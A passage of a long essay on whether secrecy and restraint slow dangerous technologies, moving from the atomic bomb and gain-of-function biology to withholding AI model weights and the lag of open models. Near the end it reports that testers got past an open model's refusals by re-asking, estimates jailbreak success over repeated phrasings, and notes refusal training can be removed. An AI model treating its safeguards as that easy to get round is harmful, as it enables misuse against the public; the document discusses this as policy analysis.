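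While trying to keep fission secret, Szilard also urged the United States to work on a bomb. He drafted the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger. From 1942 to 1946, he was chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Szilard even threatened to publish to get the government to act. By early 1940 it had done almost nothing, so he planned to publish his reactor paper unless officials asked him not to and took the research seriously. Einstein relayed this in a letter that reached the president. The government then called another meeting and asked Szilard to hold back the paper.

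Szilard worked to withhold fission research from the Germans and to start an American project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. His plan was very different from relinquishment, since it was meant to keep the weapon from one group of humans by making sure that another group had it first.

Secrecy also made it harder to discover that the fear of a German bomb was exaggerated. In February 1942, the German army decided that nuclear research would not be decisive for the war and handed it over to a civilian ministry. The Germans weren't publishing either, so the Americans didn't know about this decision and kept expanding their own project.

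Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat had already left the project, but most of his colleagues stayed and tested the first bomb in July. The United States was still at war with Japan and dropped two bombs on it in August. Many of the scientists had joined to prevent a German bomb, but they could not limit the weapon to that purpose once their government had it.

### How much the spies saved

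The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, with Flerov present, according to the Nuclear Museum. That was only 49 months after the first American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by June 1945.

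Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's view that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the Soviet program. Even that much time saved doesn't mean that the Soviets needed spies to get the bomb. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) traces the project to outstanding prewar Soviet research in nuclear physics. In the 1990s, Russian scientists and intelligence veterans were still arguing bitterly over who deserved the credit. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that national pride was at stake, since some feared that Russia could keep up only by stealing from the West.

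Even a detailed description saved less work than one might expect. Soviet physicists couldn't be sure that Fuchs was reliable, so they checked everything themselves. They also had very little uranium. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible, and by the late 1940s hundreds of thousands of people, including construction workers, were working on the project, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. The uranium came from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, where prisoners mined it. The Soviet crash program took about four years, about as long as the American one, in a country that the war had devastated.

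The Soviets also learned a great deal without spying. American scientists had been able to hide their research during the war, but the bombing of Hiroshima inevitably revealed that an atomic bomb would work. The US government published Smyth's history of the project within days of the attack.

Spies helped the Soviets much less with the hydrogen bomb than with the fission bomb. Fuchs passed on early American ideas that turned out to be wrong, and Soviet scientists spent years on a version of them that didn't work. He also passed on an idea that later became central to the American design, but nobody on either side understood its importance at the time. The Americans found a workable design in early 1951, and the Soviets found their equivalent in early 1954, apparently without learning anything useful from the American test in between.

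The gap for the hydrogen bomb was about three years, compared with four for the atomic bomb. This suggests that a capable rival who knows a weapon is possible can catch up fairly quickly without a stolen design. It doesn't show that the earlier spying was useless, because the Soviets had laboratories, factories and experienced designers by the time they worked on the hydrogen bomb.

Secrecy also strengthened the case for building the hydrogen bomb. In 1950, American supporters of the weapon won the argument partly by warning that the Soviets might be ahead. The United States had no information about Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb before the first Soviet test in August 1953.

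### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s, American officials were wondering how easily an unknown "Nth country" could design a bomb without access to secret information. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to try. A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two later left. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes how the experiment worked.

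The physicists could use only published sources and unclassified technical help. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that an expert's look of surprise wouldn't give them a hint. They finished a design in about three years of part-time work. They never built the weapon, but after their final briefing a senior weapons designer told one of them that it would have produced an explosion on the same scale as Hiroshima.

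The experiment is strong evidence that others could rediscover a secret design, though not that just anyone could. The three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could draw on two decades of published research that the wartime scientists didn't have. The designer who edited their report also argued that blueprints don't convey the understanding needed to build a weapon, some of which people learn only through practice and from experienced colleagues.

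By Clancy's figures, withholding a recipe could gain a lot of time, but three able people worked this one out in only about three years. Producing the material for a bomb would have been much harder. The report assumed it would take a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, several hundred staff, and about $10 million a year to run.

### Controlling materials instead of knowledge

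Governments had tried to control the materials long before this experiment. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. The United States would give up its weapons once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first. Stalin suspected the plan was meant to make the American monopoly permanent, and the New York Review of Books concludes that he would have rejected it even without the ban on vetoes.

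Later agreements were less demanding. In the mid-1950s, governments began to share previously secret knowledge about nuclear power, and in 1957 they set up the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear materials in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Supplier countries also agreed to restrict exports of sensitive materials and equipment.

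President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Secrecy cannot explain much of the difference, because by 1967 a few good physicists could design a bomb from published sources. Control of nuclear materials is a better explanation, and the National Security Archive calls access to them the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

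Scarce materials only partly explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Some countries with the skill and industry to build a bomb preferred to rely on an ally's protection, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had made. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. Inspections can make a secret program slower and easier to detect, but they do little to stop a government that will accept the consequences of building a bomb openly. They also work only because a nuclear bomb happens to need rare materials, a requirement that Bostrom removed in his "easy nukes" story.

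### How much delay secrecy gained

Holloway's estimate of how much time spies saved the Soviet Union is also a rough estimate of how much time perfect secrecy would have gained the United States. If nothing had leaked, the first Soviet test, in 1949, would have come months or perhaps a few years later. The Americans' actual secrecy gained them less time, and nobody can separate its effect from those of the war, the Soviet lack of uranium and Stalin's late decision to make the bomb a priority.

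Germany probably lost even less time, since it lacked suitable graphite and its army had other priorities. The silence might have mattered much more if the Germans had lacked only Fermi's measurement. Secrecy gains the most time when a rival lacks only the secret, and when few people know it and all of them want to keep it. The American physicists of 1940 nearly met the second condition, but the project later employed many thousands of people, and a few of them sympathized with the Soviet Union.

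The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, which gave governments a chance to agree on controls before a second country had one. But negotiations over the Baruch Plan were deadlocked by the end of 1946, and the United States and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the four years working on bombs.

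## What biologists have done with dangerous results

Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. They have much less control over viruses, because viruses copy themselves and many ordinary laboratories are equipped to alter them. Biologists have therefore had to rely more on their own restraint. Since the 1970s they have sometimes postponed risky experiments, which has gone much better than their occasional attempts to withhold results they already had.

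### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the kinds of recombinant DNA experiment that worried them most. Two of the signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the main technique only the year before, so they had a lot to lose from a pause. Nobody could have enforced the pause, but Berg later wrote that everyone observed it.

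The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists with some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

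The NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years because the experiments seemed much less dangerous than people had feared. James Watson later regretted signing the letter. The guidelines still apply in revised form, but in August NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes unnecessary requirements for low-risk research.

Asilomar showed that scientists can stop work when their colleagues ask them to, and people often cite it as proof that scientists can govern themselves. But they paused only some experiments, for seven months, and nobody asked them to abandon recombinant DNA for good. The organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda. They were worried about accidents, so they had no reason to keep anything secret.

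### Mousepox and the 1918 virus

The Australian researchers Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw hoped to control plagues of mice with a virus that would make the animals infertile. The mousepox virus they altered killed the mice instead, including many vaccinated ones. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so someone might try to alter smallpox in the same way. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern*, an article in the journal *Research Ethics*, notes that the techniques were "standard" and "quite simple".

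Jackson and Ramshaw discussed the danger and took advice, then published the whole result in 2001. Earlier research on a related virus had already pointed to the effect, which weakened the case for secrecy. They did not expect to find the danger, so they could not have refused to look for it. Researchers who are surprised by a dangerous result can only decide whether to withhold it.

In 2003 the editors of several leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, announced that they would occasionally change or reject a paper if publishing it would do more harm than good. A committee of the US National Academies, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, went further in a 2004 report. The Fink report listed seven kinds of experiment, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible, that experts should discuss before anyone did them or published the results. It relied mostly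 on scientists to police themselves, but it also led the government to set up an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

The board got its first important case in 2005. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and elsewhere had rebuilt the influenza virus that killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and another team had finished sequencing its genome. Officials asked the board at short notice whether the papers should be published, and its members voted unanimously in favor. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published even if the board had objected, since the government had not classified the research.

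The scientists wanted to learn what had made the virus so deadly, which could help health officials recognize a dangerous new strain. But the sequence has been public ever since and has become much easier to use. Nearly all the DNA suppliers in the MIT study that Amodei cites fulfilled an order containing it. The board could judge who was able to use the sequence in 2005, but its decision also made the sequence available to everyone who gained that ability later.

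### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably through direct contact with infected birds. It did not spread easily between people, and scientists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied this question separately, with US government funding. By 2011, both had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads in humans.

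Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that he called the experiment "stupid", its success "very bad news", and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, when the NSABB examined the papers there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results already submitted to a journal.

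In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments and that authorized researchers receive those details privately. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal power over publication, so it depended on the authors and journals to cooperate.

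In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of research for 60 days. They extended the pause, which lasted a year.

The board soon reversed its recommendation. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva and called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised papers, which made clearer, among other things, that ferrets infected through the air had not died. At the end of March, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

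*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export license to send his paper abroad. He applied under protest and got one, and *Science* published the paper in June. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* says that the journals had planned to print the redacted versions in March, so the dispute delayed publication by two or three months, and nothing was removed from the papers.

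### Was redaction futile?

According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's members did not think that possible uses in treatments, vaccines or the monitoring of wild birds could justify the risk that someone would misuse the details. They also worried that other laboratories might repeat the experiments and have an accident, but this was a secondary concern at first.

The potential harm depended partly on how deadly H5N1 is. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* gives the official count as of January 2012 as 340 deaths among 577 confirmed cases, or 59%. The virologist Peter Palese argued that this rate was far too high because hospitals count only people who are very ill. Others replied that blood tests of exposed people had not found enough mild cases to change the estimate much, and defended a range of 30% to 80%.

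The disagreement over uncounted infections mattered less than it seems to, because even with nine uncounted infections for every counted one, the death rate would have been about 6%, more than twice the usual estimate for the 1918 flu. Nobody knew whether a form that spread among people would remain as deadly, and that mattered more. The altered viruses had not killed the ferrets that caught them through the air, which is somewhat reassuring, although ferrets are only a rough guide to the effects on people.

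Supporters of publication said health officials in countries with bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. Fouchier had started with a virus from Indonesia, and governments that share their samples can reasonably object if an American committee decides who may see the results. The board's chair said the board did not want to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them, or to let the United States dominate a global issue.

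Nobody found a way to get the details to those people. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes a board member, Ken Berns, as saying that there was no good international mechanism for passing them on and no agency willing to take on the job. Even with a willing agency, the number of recipients would have been a problem. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the details. With 20 recipients, the chance of a leak within a year is about 2%, but with 500 it is about 39%. Redaction works best when few people need the information, but many people have a claim to information about a flu that threatens every country.

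Some opponents went further and claimed that redaction was futile because full drafts had already circulated. Fouchier had spoken about his results in Malta, and editors, reviewers and board members had read both papers. It is hard to check who else had seen the drafts. But a draft that reviewers have read can still be hard for an attacker to get, and the nuclear physicists of 1939 published partly because they wrongly believed that others already had their results. The claim is more persuasive when applied to the general idea of the research, which had been in the news for months.

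Two laboratories had also succeeded at almost the same time, so others could probably do it too. Redaction could at best have delayed them. A delay might still have been useful if someone had planned to use it to develop better vaccines, but the board's critics and defenders argued much more about whether to publish than about what to do in the meantime.

### From a pause in funding to a ban

Redacting a paper doesn't prevent an accident in the laboratory where the research was done. In 2014 the CDC disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers at the NIH also found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research (research that alters an organism to enhance a biological function) that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more transmissible or deadly.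 It also asked scientists with other funding to stop such work voluntarily.

Experts' estimates of how likely an accident was to start a pandemic varied so widely that few policies would make sense at both ends of the range. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each laboratory working on a virulent, transmissible flu had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting one. Fouchier replied that for work like his, the chance was below one in a billion. If ten laboratories did this research for ten years, the risk of a pandemic would be between 1% and almost 10% by Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, and less than one in ten million by Fouchier's.

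The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began to review projects one at a time. By 2019 it had approved further H5N1 research in both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

These rules applied to research funded by the US government, but the next controversy came from research funded by an American drug company that wanted a better smallpox vaccine. In January 2018, a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta in Canada described how it had made horsepox, a virus scientists believed to be extinct, from pieces of DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox isn't known to harm people, but it is closely related to the eradicated smallpox virus. The project reportedly cost about $100,000 and took six months.

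In 2016 Evans had told a WHO committee about the result, which the committee could not stop him from publishing. Two journals turned the paper down. A third, *PLOS ONE*, published it after its dual-use committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, since the paper needed only one journal to accept it. Evans argued that everyone should already have known that someone could make such a virus. He was probably right about the experts, but a working example helps an imitator more than an expert's opinion does.

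The Covid pandemic made the issue more political, because some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that combined the earlier rules and extended them to more pathogens. It still relied on universities and agencies to review each project. On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement and suspending funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

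That June, the NIH told grant holders to report any research that might fit the description. They had until the end of the month, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

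The replacement policy, which came in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research on biological agents if the research could both produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, and seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes come from the Fink report. The policy goes further than Fink's committee, which had wanted experts to discuss such experiments.

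Several features make the policy stricter than the earlier rules:

- **It covers every pathogen.** Earlier rules mostly applied to listed agents or to those that might cause a pandemic.
- **An independent body reviews doubtful cases.** It has to confirm that a project falls outside the ban, and it may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists say that they have nothing to report.
- **Scientists have to report surprises.** If a project unexpectedly turns out to meet the definition, they must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.
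- **Violations are expensive.** A scientist or institution can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy also counts information hazards as a possible harm to society, but it says little about publication beyond suggesting that journals might review such papers more strictly.

An NIH statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls this the first explicit prohibition on such research. But it is unclear exactly what the policy prohibits. The main text says that dangerous research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", while a footnote says that officials should weigh the harm against possible benefits for new medicines. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was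 meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that a broad ban would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

Much depends on the detailed guidance that the agencies still have to write. One section of the policy gives them 120 days (until 17 November 2026), and another gives them 180 days (until 16 January 2027). The suspensions of 2025 remain in force until the guidance and the review body are in place.

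The policy has two large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded research, which would take a new law to stop, and a project like Evans's, funded by a company and done in Canada, would probably escape the ban. It also lets scientists use federal money to design dangerous organisms on a computer, as long as nobody plans to make them and no country or institution on a US list of concern is involved. A design alone can be an information hazard, so this exemption may become more important as AI gets better at biology.

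### Do more checks make research safe?

*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (*Research Ethics*, 2026) appeared six months before the new policy. It argues that dual-use research can be ethical if everyone involved does their part. In its example, a virologist asks colleagues for advice, trains every year and gets approval from a university committee that consults an outside expert. The funder also reviews the project, and so does the journal before it publishes the result. The article compares these checks to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let a danger through only if the holes line up.

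If five checks each miss 30% of dangerous projects, independently of one another, all five will miss only about 0.2% of them (0.3⁵). Having several checks allows for individual failures. Even if one check failed completely, the other four would all miss only about 0.8% of dangerous projects, although according to the article a lapse by any one participant could undermine the whole system.

But the checks are seldom independent. In the article's second story, Dr. Lin has doubts about a plan to make a bird flu more transmissible. The university committee, short of time and training, approves the plan without asking an outside expert. Dr. Lin takes the approval to mean there was nothing to worry about, and the journal publishes the result without raising any concern. If nobody in the system recognizes 20% of dangerous projects as dangerous, at least that share will get through, however many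 committees review them.

Real checks look more like Dr. Lin's than Dr. Ramirez's. The article cites research showing that few life scientists get training in biosecurity, few universities have committees suited to dual-use research, and very few journals have editors with experience of it. It concludes that dual-use research today may be unethical, even if nobody intends harm. That is probably too broad, since a lack of oversight matters much more for research on a transmissible flu than for most dual-use research. But journals still seem to be working out their part. In September 2025, more than twenty years after the editors' statement, the WHO brought publishers together to compare how they handle such papers, according to its report *Governance of dual-use research*.

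Journals also check papers only after the experiment is done. As the article points out, even if an editor stopped the paper, Dr. Lin and the rest of the laboratory would still know how to make the virus and would probably have some in a freezer.

### Mirror life

A group of scientists tried to act much earlier in the case of mirror life. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some researchers had begun working toward it, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules can make good medicines. The body has trouble breaking them down, so they last longer.

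In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report in support. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the danger.

Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists argue that those of people, animals and plants might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, whose molecules have the reverse shape. The viruses that normally keep bacteria in check probably couldn't infect it either, so it could spread widely in the environment. Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) quotes the scientists' conclusion that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

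A mirror bacterium might also turn out to be harmless. It would find less food, because many nutrients would have the wrong shape for it. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers noted that the same mismatch that hides it from the immune system could also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Nobody can settle the question by observation without first making the organism, so proving the danger before stopping would require the experiment that the scientists want to avoid.

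The scientists gave their warning long before anyone could ignore it and build a mirror bacterium. They thought one was at least a decade away, and one of them, Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester, told Sankaran (2024), in *Lab-made ‘mirror bacteria’ could endanger all life on earth, scientists warn*, that it would probably take a few decades. The early timing also made it safer to speak openly, because nobody could yet act on the dangerous idea they were drawing attention to. Szilard, by contrast, could not explain why he wanted secrecy without spreading the idea of a chain reaction to people who might soon use it.

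So far scientists seem to have listened. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass said that almost everyone agreed creating mirror life was a very bad idea, and that scientists knew of no group trying to do it (Focus.ua, *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея*). The US policy of July 2026 includes mirror organisms in its funding ban. That month the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from making them. Scientists and regulators met in Singapore in September to discuss the problem.

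Scientists are more divided on whether to ban the research by law yet, and no government had formally outlawed it by September 2026, according to Huxiu. Most proposals would forbid only a mirror cell that can live and reproduce, and would still allow useful mirror molecules. But some of the tools for making large mirror molecules would also help someone make a mirror cell, so researchers could obey the ban for years and still make it much easier to break.

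### When restraint held

Biologists agreed to stop certain experiments in 1974 and 2012, and they did. But they already had results in the cases of mousepox, the 1918 virus, H5N1 and horsepox, and they published every time. This is partly because scientists who have finished an experiment may have spent years on it and need a publication to show for them, which is more to give up than a plan. Szilard had understood this when he wanted to pay young physicists not to publish.

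The comparison is a little biased against withholding, because we don't hear about results that scientists successfully kept secret. We do know of one partial success. In 2013, researchers in California described what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin but left out its genetic sequence, because no treatment seemed to work against it. The sequence later became public, and tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. This case was easier than H5N1 because only one laboratory had the toxin and it was clear that an effective treatment would make publication safe.

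The success of a pause also depends on who agrees to it. The inventors of recombinant DNA signed the 1974 letter, and Fouchier and Kawaoka both joined the 2012 pause, so the people most able to continue the work stopped. Several of the scientists who warned about mirror life are also among those best placed to make it. In the horsepox case, by contrast, one team and one company could go ahead, and nobody else had a veto. A pause is also easier to check among a few laboratories that know each other, because they read each other's papers and would hear if one of them broke it.

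Finally, scientists gave up little in the successful pauses. The pause of 1974 ended after seven months, and that of 2012 after a year. Holding off on mirror life requires more of them, because it has no planned end, but researchers can still make nearly all the medicines they had hoped for. Giving up H5N1 research permanently would be much harder, since many virologists think it could help prevent a pandemic. The American ban of 2026 will show whether a government can impose a larger sacrifice on scientists who have not agreed to it, at least those who depend on its money.

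With so few cases, it is hard to say which of these conditions matters most. In 1974 the pause came early, had the leaders' support and required little sacrifice, so any of these could explain why it held. None of the cases tested whether scientists would permanently give up something they badly wanted.

Voluntary restraint also did not reach people who worked in secret. Around the time of Asilomar, the Soviet Union was setting up its secret weapons program in breach of the 1972 treaty, and it wanted to use the new genetic techniques there. Its scientists broke no promise made at Asilomar, because the organizers had left weapons off the agenda. A government that wanted a mirror bacterium as a weapon would have to fear killing its own people too, and that fear may be a stronger protection than any promise scientists can make to each other. But it would not deter the few people who would accept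 their own destruction.

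## Does withholding powerful AI work?

Biologists have found restraint hardest once they already have a result, and an AI company that has just trained a dangerous model is in that position. It has also spent a great deal of money on the model and earns nothing from it until people can use it. The company can still withhold several things, some much more easily than others.

| What a developer can withhold | How it spreads |
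|---|---|
| The trained weights, the numbers that make up the model | Someone steals or publishes the file, and anyone can then copy it |
| The methods for training it | Staff publish papers or change employers, and rivals work the methods out for themselves |
| Access to the running model | Users share accounts, and rivals train their own models on its answers, which developers call distillation |
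| Dangerous text in the training data | Much of it is already public, so anyone can put it back |
| The news that something is possible | The company announces it, users notice it, or staff leak it |

A model's weights would be the worst thing for an AI company to lose, because a thief would need only the chips to run the finished model. By contrast, Soviet physicists who had a spy's description of the plutonium bomb still needed about four years to build one. However, a company can guard one file more easily than it can guard what hundreds of employees know.

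The hardest thing to keep secret about a technology is that it is possible. A company can't sell a model without showing people what it can do, and a company that sells nothing may still reveal its progress by going quiet, as American physicists did in 1940 when they stopped publishing research on nuclear fission.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to withhold a language model. Its model GPT-2 could write fairly convincing paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a paper about the model but released only a small version, with about a twelfth of the parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

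In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, had already published their own version of the full-sized model, which took about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release a copy even earlier, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His restraint didn't prevent a copy from coming out, because only one other team had to decide to release one.

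OpenAI couldn't be sure in advance that GPT-2 would be harmless, although it looks harmless now and some researchers mocked the company's warnings at the time. A staged release is an easy way to find out, since the developer can see how people misuse a weaker model before giving them the stronger one. This works only if misuse shows up quickly and the weaker model can't do anything terrible.

Few people could copy a leading model for $50,000 today. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, published in November, for which one stage of training used 10,500 advanced Nvidia chips over four weeks. So far fewer groups could take a leading developer's place than in 2019. But a single company with that much money can make its model available to everyone, as Reflection did.

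### How far behind are open models?

A company that withholds its model's weights gains time until somebody else publishes an equally good model. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives some idea of how long this takes.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). They combined scores from many tests into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

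"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of calculations on resampled scores. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. They also think their method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't prepare for, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

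Other measures give similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. It scored 51, while the best closed model scored 60. The lag was longer at first. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. But the first really capable open reasoning model came only four months after OpenAI introduced that kind of model with o1-preview in September 2024.

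For the self-destruction argument, open models' lag in dangerous abilities matters more than their lag in general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, measures their lag in the ability to break into computers. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The institute had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

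The gap in cyber ability between open and closed models may have stopped narrowing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, though on a different set of tests. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

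### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before attackers have anything as good. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses every three months. About 40% would be left after four months and 20% after seven. The three extra months would halve what an attacker could exploit, so delay is worthwhile even if nobody can keep the ability secret for good.

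The preparation has to be finished before the developer releases the open model, because the release can't be undone. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, though AISI found that the safeguards barely hindered its testers anyway. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, the testers just asked again. It was also cheaper to run, at about $1.19 for one long attempt on the simulated network compared with $85 for the closed models, although the closed models got further.

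Open developers try to make their models refuse dangerous requests. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests on average and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried five phrasings of a harmful request would get an answer about 44% of the time (1 − 0.889⁵). A determined attacker could also train the model to stop refusing.

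Some evidence suggests that defenders may not be able to use the time well. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. AI is therefore shortening the time users have to install a fix. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

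Withholding a powerful AI helps more with cyber defense than with defense against pathogens. Six months would be enough to warn laboratories and DNA suppliers about a pathogen, but probably not to develop a vaccine and give it to billions of people.

### What if the leaders stopped?

If the leading companies stopped, they might delay powerful AI by much more than four months, because the companies that train open models would have no one to follow. The four-month lag arose while the leaders kept going, and the companies behind them could read their papers, hire their staff, train on their models' answers, and see from each new product what was worth attempting.

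A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the leaders gain v points a year on some index of ability, and that the followers would gain w points a year on their own. The leaders are G points ahead, and a dangerous model lies D points beyond where the leaders are now. If the leaders carry on, they will reach it in D/v years. If they stop, the followers will reach it in (G + D)/w years. Stopping therefore delays the dangerous model by

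(G + D)/w − D/v.

Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 points, so let G be 8, and suppose v is 16 and D is 24. If the followers are as fast on their own as the leaders were, the delay is six months, the same as the lag. If they are only half as fast, the delay is two and a half years. If the leaders' staff and chips moved to the followers and made them a third faster than the leaders had been, there would be no delay.

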